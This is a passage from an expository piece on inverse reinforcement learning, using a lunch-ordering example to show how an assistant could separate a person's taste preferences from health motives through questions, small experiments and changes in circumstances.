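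Later work uses adversarial IRL without relying on this restriction. In some simulations, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* takes the choice probabilities from an adversarial IRL model, discards the reward the model learned, and computes a new reward from a known payoff.

### What an assistant could do

An assistant that works with one person can gather evidence that a sales record doesn't contain. The person in the opening example, who orders salad 67 per cent of the time, may enjoy burgers more by 2 units but eat salad for their health, or may like salad more by 0.7 units.

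The assistant can ask the person which meal tastes better. A rough answer is enough, because the two explanations imply different answers. Asking for separate ratings of taste and health works in the same way. However, people may give the more respectable reason for their choice, or not know their real one. A question about a changed situation, such as "What would you order today if your blood pressure were normal?", gets closer to what the assistant needs. But it requires people to predict their own choices, which they can do badly, as when they buy gym memberships and then stay at home.

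The assistant could also offer two bowls of salad that differ only in their future effects. Suppose one contains a tasteless ingredient that lowers blood pressure. If the person believes this and the ingredient raises the value of the later state by 1, the action value rises by 0.9. Someone who eats for their health will then pick that bowl 71 per cent of the time, while someone who eats salad only for its taste will pick each bowl equally often. The offer is an exclusion restriction the assistant has created. The person's choices would show whether they care about their blood pressure, but not how much they think ordinary salad helps, so the assistant would still have to ask about that belief.

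The most direct evidence comes when circumstances change by themselves. Once the person's blood pressure has come down and salad no longer has a health advantage, someone who prefers burgers by 2 will order salad only 12 per cent of the time, while someone who likes salad will carry on as before. Ten lunches would distinguish them about 98 per cent of the time. But an assistant that has been placing the orders automatically observes no choices, so it has to recognise that a reason for the old choice may have disappeared and let the person choose again.

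Even then, the person may take a while to react, as car buyers did with petrol prices. They may keep ordering salad for some weeks out of habit, or because nobody has told them the test result. Months of eating salad may also have changed what they like. The assistant would then learn what they enjoy now, which is what it needs for tomorrow's order, but would be wrong to conclude that they had enjoyed salad all along.

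Questions and experiments also take up the person's time. The assistant needs them only when the competing explanations lead to different meal recommendations, and the best question is one whose answer would change the meal order.
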